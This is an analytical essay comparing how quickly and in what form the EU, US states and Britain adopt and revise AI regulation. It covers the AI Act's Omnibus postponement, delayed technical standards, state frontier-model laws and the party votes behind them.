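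Britain may not have a law on frontier developers for some time. The government first promised one in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, as Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) noted. About 20 months later, ministers had still not held a consultation, the usual first step towards a British law, according to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). At the 2026 Labour Party conference, Kanishka Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reported. In its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 20 November, the government again stressed the role of existing regulators.

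Burnham hopes to agree the Manchester Compact at the G20 summit in November 2027. If a bill has to wait until then, Britain will have gone 60 months without one since ChatGPT's release. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to introduce safeguards before the summit, according to Business Quarter, but the British government has set no timetable for a bill.

### The AI Act and the Omnibus

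The AI Act's rules on hiring tools will start to apply in December 2027, 79 months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The original schedule would have taken 63 months, and the Omnibus added 16. The rules on AI inside products such as medical devices and toys will start to apply in August 2028, 87 months after the proposal.

Even then, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The Lyon company could start selling its CV-ranking tool in November 2027, and that version would be exempt unless it was later substantially modified. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified, more than nine years after the proposal.

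The Omnibus passed much faster. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Officials then suggested, in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), that ministers adopt it without debate, as an "A" item. The Council's *Voting result* (2026) shows that employment and health ministers did so on 29 June.

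The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, a little over eight months after it was proposed. Votes, signatures and publication after the deal took nearly a third of that time. The EU therefore passed the Omnibus about a month faster than either California or New York passed its frontier law, although 27 governments had a say in it.

The eight months the Omnibus took show that the EU's procedure can be quick, but not that the EU could write a new AI law that quickly. Everyone involved had a reason to hurry, because under the old timetable the rules for hiring tools would have started on 2 August, six days after the Omnibus took effect (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Agreeing on a new date is also much easier than agreeing on which uses of AI are dangerous.

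### Repairing a faulty law

Repair time is the hardest of the four to measure, because officials often know about a fault long before they admit it. In the EU's case, the high-risk rules were due to start before the technical standards for them were ready. Fixing this took eight months from the Commission's formal proposal, or 14 months from April 2025, when the European standards bodies missed their original deadline.

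New York was quicker. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 but objected in an accompanying memo that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Twenty days later the sponsor introduced the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed and replaced the main text. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, about three months after the memo and more than nine months after the legislature passed the version she disliked in June 2025.

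Alston & Bird gave 19 March as the date when the original act would take effect. Hochul signed the replacement eight days after that date, so the stricter original seems to have been law, on paper, for about a week.

Colorado was the slowest of those that finished. Its replacement law came 24 months after Governor Polis had asked for changes, even though Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout. The EU took eight months, or 14 at most, with far more people to satisfy, which weakens the claim that states correct their mistakes quickly. Delays also happen outside Europe. California postponed its AI Transparency Act, which was due to start in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

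If the fault in British law is the lack of duties on frontier developers, the government recognised it in July 2024 and, more than 28 months later, has still not fixed it.

### Why the comparison is imperfect

The laws differ greatly in breadth. The AI Act covers hiring, policing, credit, medical devices and chatbots, while SB 53 covers one kind of risk from a handful of companies. A system that takes longer to produce a much broader law may still have performed better. Comparing only the duties on general-purpose models removes some of this difference, but the EU rules for those models also cover copyright and many smaller developers.

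Biden's executive order has no passage time to compare with a statute's, because officials drafted it in private and nobody voted on it. Since it needed no vote, it was quick to issue and easy to cancel. It also created only a duty to report, which is less than SB 53 requires.

Britain has not yet adopted the bill it promised, so the time from promise to adoption will be at least 28 months. It may be 40, or the bill may never pass. Medical researchers face the same problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial, because they know only the minimum survival time. Leaving the bill out of the comparison would make Britain look faster than it should.

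Leaving out failed bills also makes the American figures look faster. State legislatures enacted only about one in eight of their 2025 AI bills, and many of the contentious ones died, so the averages exclude them. Most of the Commission's proposals eventually become law, so the EU figures include its slowest negotiations. A fair comparison would measure how long a system takes to deal with a problem, including failed attempts. By that measure, Congress has tried repeatedly but still has no general AI law 48 months after ChatGPT's release.

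Finally, an enforceable rule is one that an authority could enforce. None of these dates says whether it has.

### What the vetoes explain

Veto player theory correctly predicted that the US Congress would stall and that people who wanted rules would turn to presidents and states. The three states that passed frontier laws each have two chambers and a governor, which gives them as many formal vetoes as the federal government has, leaving aside the Senate's 60-vote rule. But in each state one party held both chambers and the governorship, which made agreement easier. One-party control does not always produce agreement, however, and it did not among Colorado's legislators.

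The theory also fits the AI Act's 38 months of negotiation. The Omnibus looks like an exception, since the same institutions with the same vetoes needed only eight months. This is probably because a veto normally preserves current law, but this time the law was already due to change. Anyone who blocked the Omnibus would have got the full high-risk rules in August, before the standards were ready. Compared with that, many different proposals could look like an improvement to everyone. The theory can accommodate this, though it did not predict it. The Omnibus also reopened the Act early, which is some evidence against the prediction that EU laws last, although it moved the dates and left most of the duties in place.

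The lead time between a law's adoption and its application is a bigger problem for the theory that vetoes explain delay. Vetoes can directly account for less than half of the wait for the AI Act's rules on hiring. Of the 79 months between the Act's proposal and the date those rules apply, nearly 42 come after adoption, when nobody could still veto it. Lawmakers chose a long lead time and then extended it because the standards and national authorities were late.

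Ministers have not tried to pass an AI bill, so the Online Safety Act, which successive Conservative governments wanted, is a better test of how fast Britain can legislate. The government published a white paper in April 2019 and introduced the bill in March 2022, and Parliament passed it in October 2023. The first main duties became enforceable in March 2025. The bill took 19 months to pass, half as long as the AI Act but twice as long as SB 53. The whole process, from white paper to enforcement, took 71 months, nearly as long as the AI Act's 79. A government with a majority can pass a bill quickly once the bill is written, but it can spend years deciding what the bill should say.

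To rank the three systems properly, researchers would need to measure the same four intervals for dozens of technology laws in each, including bills that failed. The EU took 8 months to pass the Omnibus, 22 to pass the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, and 51 to pass the GDPR, so two or three cases can make it look either quick or slow. Researchers would also need the date of the first penalty under each law, and internal documents that show when officials first knew of a fault. For AI, the most useful comparison would follow one duty, such as reporting a serious incident, from the first proposal to the first time an authority punished a company for breaking it.

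## The criticism that the EU reacts slowly to new technology

The EU passed the Omnibus in eight months, but its rules on hiring tools will have needed more than six years to take effect. Defenders of the EU can correctly cite the first figure, and critics the second. The figures don't settle whether the EU reacts too slowly, partly because the critics disagree about what it did wrong.

### Three complaints about timing

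Some critics think the EU acts too late, after a technology has already spread. Others think it acts too early, based on guesses about what the technology will do. A third complaint is that the EU cannot quickly correct a rule that turns out to be wrong. People often describe all three as "slowness", although they call for different remedies, such as legislating sooner in the first case and waiting longer in the second.

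Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, has made versions of all three complaints. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, a speech given a year after his report on Europe's economy, Draghi (2025) dismissed the usual excuses for the EU's slowness as "complacency" and asked for results "within months, not years". He said the EU had yet to prove that it could adapt its rules to fast-changing technology. But he also wanted the EU to pause the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks", which amounts to a complaint that it had acted too early.

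These demands conflict less than they seem to. Draghi mostly wants the EU to move faster on energy grids, investment and merger policy. He said the EU can act "fastest and most decisively" on regulation, and he would rather it judged AI models by the risks they have already demonstrated.

Draghi also noted that the United States produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU 3. The AI Act cannot have caused much of that gap, because its duties on model developers did not begin until August 2025. He gave more relevant evidence about an older law, the GDPR, citing research that it had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American firms.

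Companies had asked for a pause well before Draghi did. Kroet and Genovese (2025) mention repeated calls from businesses to "stop the clock". In an open letter that July, more than 40 company leaders, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, requested a two-year delay. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November, the trade group CCIA welcomed the postponement but complained that the EU had missed a chance to update the "outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk, as quoted by Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

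Lee-Makiyama and Lozano accuse the EU of regulating too quickly, a habit they describe as "regulate fast and break things". They also report the criticism that it introduced binding law before it fully understood the technology's effects.

Safety advocates and consumer groups mostly complain that protection comes too late. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned after the Commission's proposal that "a person could be denied a loan because of a biased AI model". A year later, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

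### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge explained why governments often get the timing wrong. A government can change the course of a new technology cheaply, but it does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the technology and people have organised their lives around it, so change is slow and expensive.

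One of Collingridge's examples is the car. In the early 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. Nobody then could have written sensible rules about traffic jams or leaded petrol, and by the time anyone could, whole towns depended on the car.

The dilemma means critics can accuse almost any technology law of bad timing. A government that writes a rule in 2021 has to guess about 2026, but waiting until 2026 leaves five years of harm unaddressed. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, rather than rely on better forecasts, which he did not think would solve the problem. On that view, the complaint about correction matters most, because a government that can fix its mistakes quickly can risk acting early.

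The advice is harder to follow with laws than it sounds, because companies spend money to comply with a rule and need to know what it will be. If they expect lawmakers to change it soon, they have less reason to prepare, and those that prepared early are left worse off.

### A draft without general-purpose models

The Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. General-purpose models have no single purpose, so the draft placed no obligations on their developers. If the Lyon company had built its tool on such a model, the company alone would have been responsible for the result.

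Lee-Makiyama and Lozano list facial recognition, driverless cars and targeted advertising among the concerns behind the early drafts. General-purpose models were somewhat foreseeable, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months before the Commission published its text, and it could write passable essays and simple code. But few people outside the industry had used it, and nobody had a list of proven harms to regulate.

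Some governments noticed the gap before the public did. The Council agreed its version of the bill on 6 December 2022 and included a section on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, too recently for the section to be a response to it. But the section left the Commission to work out the duties later.

Parliament went much further in June 2023. Its version would have required developers of what it called foundation models to assess and reduce risks, check their training data and register their models. Developers of chatbots and image generators would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used for training. Negotiators agreed on the final rules for these models in December 2023, despite resistance from France, Germany and Italy. The rules gave nearly all developers basic duties and reserved the demanding ones for developers of models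 with systemic risk.

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano call the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" that sped up a law which might otherwise have failed. The EU had already proposed a bill, saw that it omitted something important, and changed it before adoption. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the EU ignores new technology.

However, Bertuzzi, Hersey and Miller (2024) report in *A global AI rulebook?* that lawmakers rushed the AI Act into a political agreement and that readers soon found flaws in the text. For the first six months after the Act's bans took effect, no authority would be in place to enforce them. Companies that fine-tuned someone else's model (trained it a little further for a particular task) worried that they might take on the developer's duties.

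The Commission dealt with the second problem through guidelines in the summer of 2025. Under these, a company generally takes on those duties only if changing the model takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines needed no vote in Parliament or the Council, so the EU can correct some mistakes without amending the law.

The EU could deal with CCIA's complaint in a similar way. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. As computing gets cheaper, more models pass a fixed threshold each year, and companies think the figure should rise so that it covers only the most advanced. A safety advocate can answer that a model able to help someone build a biological weapon is still dangerous even if twenty other companies have similar models.

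### Technical standards that did not exist yet

The AI Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are optional, but a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Until the relevant standard exists, the Lyon company knows that its ranking tool must be appropriately accurate, but it has no target figure and no agreed way to measure accuracy.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, points out that both are private. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, which send experts from companies, universities and campaign groups. According to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, the joint committee on AI has hundreds of experts from 35 countries and is the largest ever seen in European standardisation.

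A group of experts first drafts a standard and circulates it for comments. The national bodies then hold a public enquiry, in which outsiders can object, and normally a final vote. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks the standard against the Act after publication. Companies that follow the standard get the presumption of compliance only after the Commission approves it and puts a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

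The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), so the AI Act's timetable required the largest committee in the field to work about three times as fast as usual. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average to four years. Even at that pace, the standards would have arrived in May 2027, nine months after the original start date for the rules on hiring tools.

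AI was also harder to standardise than most subjects. Experts can often start from existing international standards, but Smith, who specialises in AI standards, says the Commission requested some standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". Committee members disagreed on important points and had to reach consensus. They also had to begin before the law was final, because the Commission sent its request 13 months before the Act's adoption and later amended the request.

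EU lawmakers had plenty of warning that the AI standards could be late. Smith mentions a cement standard that has been under revision for more than a decade. Most makers of certain radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments because a cybersecurity standard was not ready until 2025. Bertuzzi and colleagues reported in November 2024 that the AI standards were behind schedule, a year before the Commission proposed any postponement.

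CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the standards bodies adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next edition. This probably saved months, but people with unresolved objections now have to wait. Smith describes heated debates over who could take part and how the committee worked.

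Someone had already complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission ensures transparency in this process. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). But two days later she said she wanted more openness from the bodies that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

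The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers a company's quality management system, meaning the procedures and records the company uses to control its own work. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date the standard takes legal effect, more than ten weeks after the rules for hiring tools would have started under the old timetable. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas that other standards will cover.

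### Why late standards held up the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules could legally have started even though the standards were late. The Lyon company could have assessed its own tool in August 2026, but it would have had to invent its own tests and hope that an authority later accepted them. Smith says that proving compliance without standards is more complex and expensive. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to do it, but a small one may stop selling the tool.

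Companies that sell biometric systems, such as face recognition, had a worse problem, because some might have needed a certificate that nobody could issue. The Act lets them assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, which a national authority must first approve. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Hanane Taidi, who runs the trade association for assessment companies, told Armangau that without those authorities the system "cannot fully function".

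If standards are late, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and companies that follow them also get the presumption of compliance. It might have done so in 2025 and kept the original date. Civil servants would then have had to settle in months what hundreds of specialists had not settled in two years, and the result could have been poor. Still, the EU chose to postpone, although supporters of the delay tended to present it as the only option.

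### What the Omnibus changed

Most of the public argument was about the new dates, but the Omnibus also changed what the Act covers. The table lists the main changes, with details from Cooley.

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
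| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Supervised test schemes in each member state | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Sexual images of people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
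| General-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025 | Same schedule |

The European Union published the Omnibus in July 2026. In the preamble, lawmakers say they set new dates because the standards and national authorities were late. They say that keeping the old date would have risked making the rules less effective and would have raised costs too much.

Lawmakers also narrowed the high-risk category for AI inside products. Such software now counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure could endanger people or property. A program that helps a washing machine use less water would normally fall outside the definition. Lawmakers exempted machinery from most of the Act and told the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

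The new ban is the part that responds most directly to technology. The preamble gives the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024 as the reason for it. For companies that supply AI systems, the ban covers any system intended to produce such images. It also covers general image generators that predictably produce them when users ask, if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this, which may include filters, refusals and action against users who get round them. A person or company that only uses a system breaks the ban only by using it to produce such images. Cartoons and images made with the person's explicit consent remain legal.

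Parliament and the Council also rejected part of the Commission's plan for the dates. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start six months after it decided that standards or adequate substitutes were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Collingridge might have liked this, because it made the start date depend on what people had learned. But CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that it gave companies a "moving target". The final law has fixed dates, so companies can plan, but the EU will face the same difficulty again if the standards are not ready in 2027.

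### The replies to the critics

Defenders of the EU can point out that its duties for general-purpose models became binding in August 2025, and that neither Congress nor the British Parliament has yet passed a comparable law. This is a good answer to the claim that the US federal government or the UK acted faster, but it does not show that the EU acted fast enough for the technology. California's much smaller law took effect only five months after the EU's duties and became enforceable before them.

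A better reply is that some delay improves a law. If the EU had adopted the Commission's draft within a year, the AI Act would have contained nothing about the models behind ChatGPT. The Act covers them partly by luck, since nobody slowed the negotiations to wait for such models. But the long negotiations gave lawmakers time to notice what was missing, and after a quicker procedure they would have had to start again with an amendment.

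Negotiations also improved the Omnibus. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they themselves judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council kept a simpler version of the requirement, as Cooley reports, so outsiders can still see which companies have exempted their own products. The two institutions also restored a stricter test for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias.

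Cutting out these stages can be a mistake. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Euronews in November 2025 that the omnibus procedure bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations. The Ombudsman has found maladministration in how the Commission fast-tracked three other proposals, on company due diligence, farming and migrant smuggling. The Commission had not properly explained or documented why it skipped normal steps. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* describes those cases, which did not include the AI Omnibus.

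However, consultation explains only some of the delay. Delay also occurs when a government takes an extra year to name its AI authority, which does not improve the law.

Defenders also cite the speed of the Omnibus. Critics reply that passing a postponement quickly is not the same as adapting to a technology. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and the Omnibus left most of them in place. People who think the Act is too lenient can also argue that the Omnibus did not adapt the law to the technology. The University of Turku post warns against letting adaptation become "a euphemism for regulatory retreat".

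The counter-reply is mostly right. The EU moved the date for hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027 because its own preparations were late, not because AI had changed in a way that made the later date better. The eight-month figure also makes the EU look faster than it was, because the trade press was already reporting in November 2024 that the standards were behind, 20 months before the amendment. The ban on nudification apps is an exception, but hardly anyone wanted to defend those apps, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the EU could change a rule that powerful companies or governments cared about.

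Postponing the high-risk rules also does not answer Draghi's question about their drawbacks, because nobody can learn much about the rules' drawbacks or benefits until companies have to follow them. The same was true of Colorado's original law. Draghi's preference for judging AI by demonstrated risks has a similar weakness, because the proof that a ranking tool is biased is in company records, and one purpose of the postponed rules is to make sure that those records exist.

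### Which complaint the evidence supports

The evidence best supports the complaint that the EU acted too early on guesses, though in a narrower form than critics usually give it. Lawmakers already had evidence that hiring software might discriminate. Reuters had reported in 2018 that Amazon gave up an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down women's CVs. But lawmakers guessed how soon specialists could write standards and how soon 27 governments could appoint authorities. In 2021 the Commission also guessed that it could regulate AI by intended purpose alone. All these guesses were wrong, and the first two are the main reason the high-risk rules are now late.

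Few people would have worked on European standards for high-risk AI without a law that called for them, so waiting for the standards before passing the law would probably have risked waiting indefinitely. This justifies passing the law early, but it doesn't justify fixing the start date before anyone knew how long the preparation would take.

Britain offers a partial test of whether the EU would have done better to wait, because British ministers say they want to understand the technology before legislating. The case against the EU's early start will be stronger if Britain eventually passes a law that companies can follow from its first day, and weaker if it passes nothing or takes several more years to pass a law as vague as the EU's.

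Whether the EU acts too late depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime, and nobody has measured that. Researchers could run the same CVs through hiring tools sold in Europe before and after December 2027 and compare how the tools rank men and women. If the rankings become much fairer, the safety advocates and consumer groups were right about what the delay would do, but if they barely change, the 16 extra months did applicants little harm.

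It is still unclear whether the EU can correct the substance of its rules as well as their dates. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a good test because they were barely on the market when the EU adopted the Act. The AI Office is at least following the subject. Uuk reports that it briefed the Act's advisory forum in November 2026 on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If the EU finds that its rules fit agents badly and amends them without being forced to by a deadline, the criticism will be much weaker. A second postponement of the rules on hiring tools would strengthen it.

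## Whether elections and coalitions explain what the rules say

How quickly a rule is adopted depends partly on how many people must agree to it, but its content depends more on who those people are and what they want. Electoral systems affect the content by determining which parties enter parliament and government, though a party changes a law only if it wants something different from the others.

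If institutions shape the content of AI rules, the three systems should produce different kinds of rules. Proportional representation gives most EU countries coalition governments and leaves the European Parliament without a majority party, so an EU law should contain concessions to many parties, including small ones. When one party holds a US state's governorship and both legislative chambers, it can ignore the other party, so that state's AI laws should follow party lines. A US federal law should contain only what both parties can accept. The content of a British law should depend almost entirely on what the prime minister and a few colleagues want.

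The most useful cases are those where a different election result or a different coalition would probably have produced a different text.

### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

The most serious late dispute over the AI Act concerned foundation models, which the final law calls general-purpose AI models. By autumn 2023, Parliament wanted binding duties for all their developers. Spain, which held the Council's presidency, was working on a tiered system with stricter duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed both. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes this reversal to pressure from the three countries' AI companies. The best known were Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, both of which were building models to compete with OpenAI's.

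Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes a joint paper that the three governments circulated on 18 November. They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself, and they wanted a code of conduct instead of binding rules. Developers would publish a technical sheet for each model, covering its intended uses and the results of bias studies. Companies would face penalties only for repeated breaches of the code.

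Under the Council's voting rules, the three countries needed only one more government to block the Act, and Parliament could block it too. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said a few days earlier that leaving foundation models to a future body was "not the desired scenario". The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties.

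Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after more than 37 hours of talks. Parliament got binding duties backed by fines, while the three governments got light duties for most developers, with heavier ones only above a threshold that probably only a few American models met at the time. The voluntary Code of Practice also kept something of the governments' proposed code of conduct.

Different institutions would probably have produced a different text. Parliament alone would have given every developer of a foundation model the broad duties it voted for in June 2023, while the three governments alone would have let a developer break the code once without penalty. The compromise makes sense only because each side could block the law and both preferred a weaker version to none.

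But this is evidence about the division of power between Parliament and the Council, and only weak evidence about electoral systems. France elects its president and deputies in two-round contests that favour large parties, Germany uses proportional representation, and Italy mixes proportional and district seats. Their governments also ranged from a right-wing coalition in Italy to one led by Social Democrats in Germany. All three still took the same position, probably because they wanted Europe to have its own AI companies.

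### What Germany's coalition changed

The Social Democrats, the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) governed Germany at the time. The FDP had won 11.5% of the vote in 2021 but held the digital ministry. When German coalition partners disagree about an EU law, Germany usually abstains in the Council, which has the same effect as voting against. Proportional representation could therefore let a small party withhold the support of the EU's most populous country.

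Germany might well have taken much the same position in November 2023 without the FDP in its coalition. The minutes of a parliamentary committee, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), suggest that support for it went beyond that party. Anna Christmann, a Green politician speaking for the economy ministry, told the committee that the government's position was very clear. It wanted to treat the development of a model separately from its use, and to ask developers mainly for transparency and general information. Reinhard Brandl, from the opposition Christian Democrats, also worried about strict rules. He said that 73% of large models came from the United States and 15% from China, and asked how Europe could produce more.

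The coalition did split two months later, when governments had to approve the December deal. The Social Democrats and Greens supported it, but the FDP's digital minister, Volker Wissing, held out and the chancellor's office had to step in, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024). Germany's vote mattered because France and Italy have only about 28% of the EU's population. To block the deal without Germany, they would have needed at least two more countries with another 7% between them, such as Poland and a small state.

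Wissing dropped his opposition on 30 January 2024. He said he had won improvements for small and medium-sized companies (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence*) and had "campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules" (BNN Bloomberg, *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition*). According to *EU: Member states unanimously approve AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024), however, Wissing's coalition partners had left him isolated, and Germany's decision tipped the balance against France. All 27 governments approved the deal on 2 February.

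The FDP could delay Germany's decision but could not rewrite a text that 26 other governments and Parliament had already negotiated. Small coalition parties probably have more influence earlier, when a government is still working out its position, though this is much harder to observe. They may also have influence later, because, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission still had about 20 pieces of secondary legislation to issue and national experts would help staff the AI Office.

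### The party votes before and after the 2024 election

The European Parliament voted on the AI Act in March 2024, three months before the European elections, and on the Omnibus in June 2026, two years after them. The table shows each political group's votes for, votes against and abstentions. The figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's pages *Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

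| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 153 / 1 / 4 | 167 / 0 / 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129 / 0 / 1 | 114 / 4 / 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80 / 2 / 7 | 57 / 0 / 11 |
| Greens | 58 / 6 / 0 | 35 / 2 / 9 |
| The Left | 4 / 21 / 4 | 8 / 31 / 2 |
| Conservatives and Reformists (national conservative) | 38 / 8 / 13 | 13 / 0 / 62 |
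| Identity and Democracy in 2024; Patriots for Europe in 2026 (right-wing populist) | 41 / 1 / 11 | 20 / 6 / 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | Did not exist | 0 / 0 / 22 |
| Members without a group | 20 / 7 / 9 | 9 / 14 / 5 |
| Total | 523 / 46 / 49 | 423 / 57 / 174 |

The three centre groups, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and the liberals, cast 69% of the votes for the AI Act and 80% of those for the Omnibus. The share from the groups to the right of the EPP fell from 15% to 8%. The Omnibus would still have passed, by 390 to 225, if every member of those groups who took part in the vote had opposed it.

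Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Conservatives and Reformists, said that the Omnibus did not simplify enough, Agence Europe reported, so the right did not abstain out of loyalty to the original Act. The Greens and the Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, although most Greens eventually voted for the Omnibus and both groups welcomed its ban on nudification apps. Before negotiating with the governments, Parliament had adopted its own version by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The right presumably supported that version in large numbers and then found that the final deal simplified too little.

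The majority stayed the same, but the alternatives to it changed a good deal. In March 2024 the Socialists, liberals, Greens and Left together had 351 of 705 members, two short of a majority. By June 2026 they had 311 of 718. Over the same period, the EPP and the groups to its right grew from 305 members to 377, which is a majority. *Europe's misaligned conversations* (2025) similarly attributes Parliament's overall move to the right less to new alliances with the far right than to the disappearance of other possible coalitions.

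The balance of seats in the previous Parliament affected its position on the AI Act. In June 2023 the EPP wanted to let police use live facial recognition in certain cases, such as searches for missing children. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reports that the Socialists, liberals, Greens and Left opposed this, and The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* records that the EPP lost. The same proposal would have a much better chance in the current Parliament. But the final Act already allows police some of these uses because national governments insisted on them in the trilogue, so an election can change Parliament's opening position without changing the law very much.

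The EPP already uses its new majority on other subjects. CEPS's *The EU is looking more and more like an EPP-led minority government* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, finds that the three centre groups still carry about 85% of plenary votes. It also finds that the EPP has turned to the right to loosen rules on deforestation and corporate sustainability and to toughen migration law. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, cites a count of more than 20 occasions since 2024 when the EPP voted with the far right. The Socialists know that the EPP has this option, so they may have accepted more postponement in the Omnibus than they would have before 2024. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from the votes, because the delay to the standards gave the Socialists a good reason to agree anyway.

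Party group does not explain every vote. On the AI Act, 65 of the 73 French members who took part voted in favour. On the Omnibus, only 7 of 73 voted in favour and 57 abstained. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that French liberals and Socialists largely abstained, while most of their European colleagues voted for the Omnibus.

### One-party control in the American states

The three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, all have a Democratic governor and Democratic majorities in both chambers, which fits the claim that one-party control makes such laws possible. But Democrats had the same control of about fifteen states in 2025, and most of those states have no frontier law. In Colorado, which Democrats also controlled, they failed for two years to agree on how to revise their own AI Act.

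Illinois might not have needed one-party control to pass SB 315. Its House passed the bill unanimously, so a chamber with a Republican majority could have passed the same text if its leaders had allowed a vote. Party control may matter mainly because the majority decides which bills reach the floor.

Democrats held power in California both when the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and when he signed the milder SB 53 a year later, so one-party control cannot explain the difference between the two bills. Democrats disagreed among themselves, and according to Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, the opponents of SB 1047 included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Representative Zoe Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and Representatives Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna thought the bill would stifle innovation in Silicon Valley. In New York, too, a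 Democratic governor made a Democratic legislature accept weaker duties.

When one party holds every veto, most of the bargaining takes place within that party, and the governor has the strongest position because the legislature rarely overrides a veto. Illinois got a stricter law than the other two states partly because Governor Pritzker was willing to sign one.

Utah's institutions were as favourable to a frontier AI bill as California's, because one party controls the governorship and legislature in each state. Doug Fiefia's bill still failed in Utah after the White House opposed it. A Republican president can put pressure on Republican legislators that Democrats in California or New York can ignore. The difference between Utah and California is therefore better evidence for the influence of national parties than of state institutions.

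### What the statistics show

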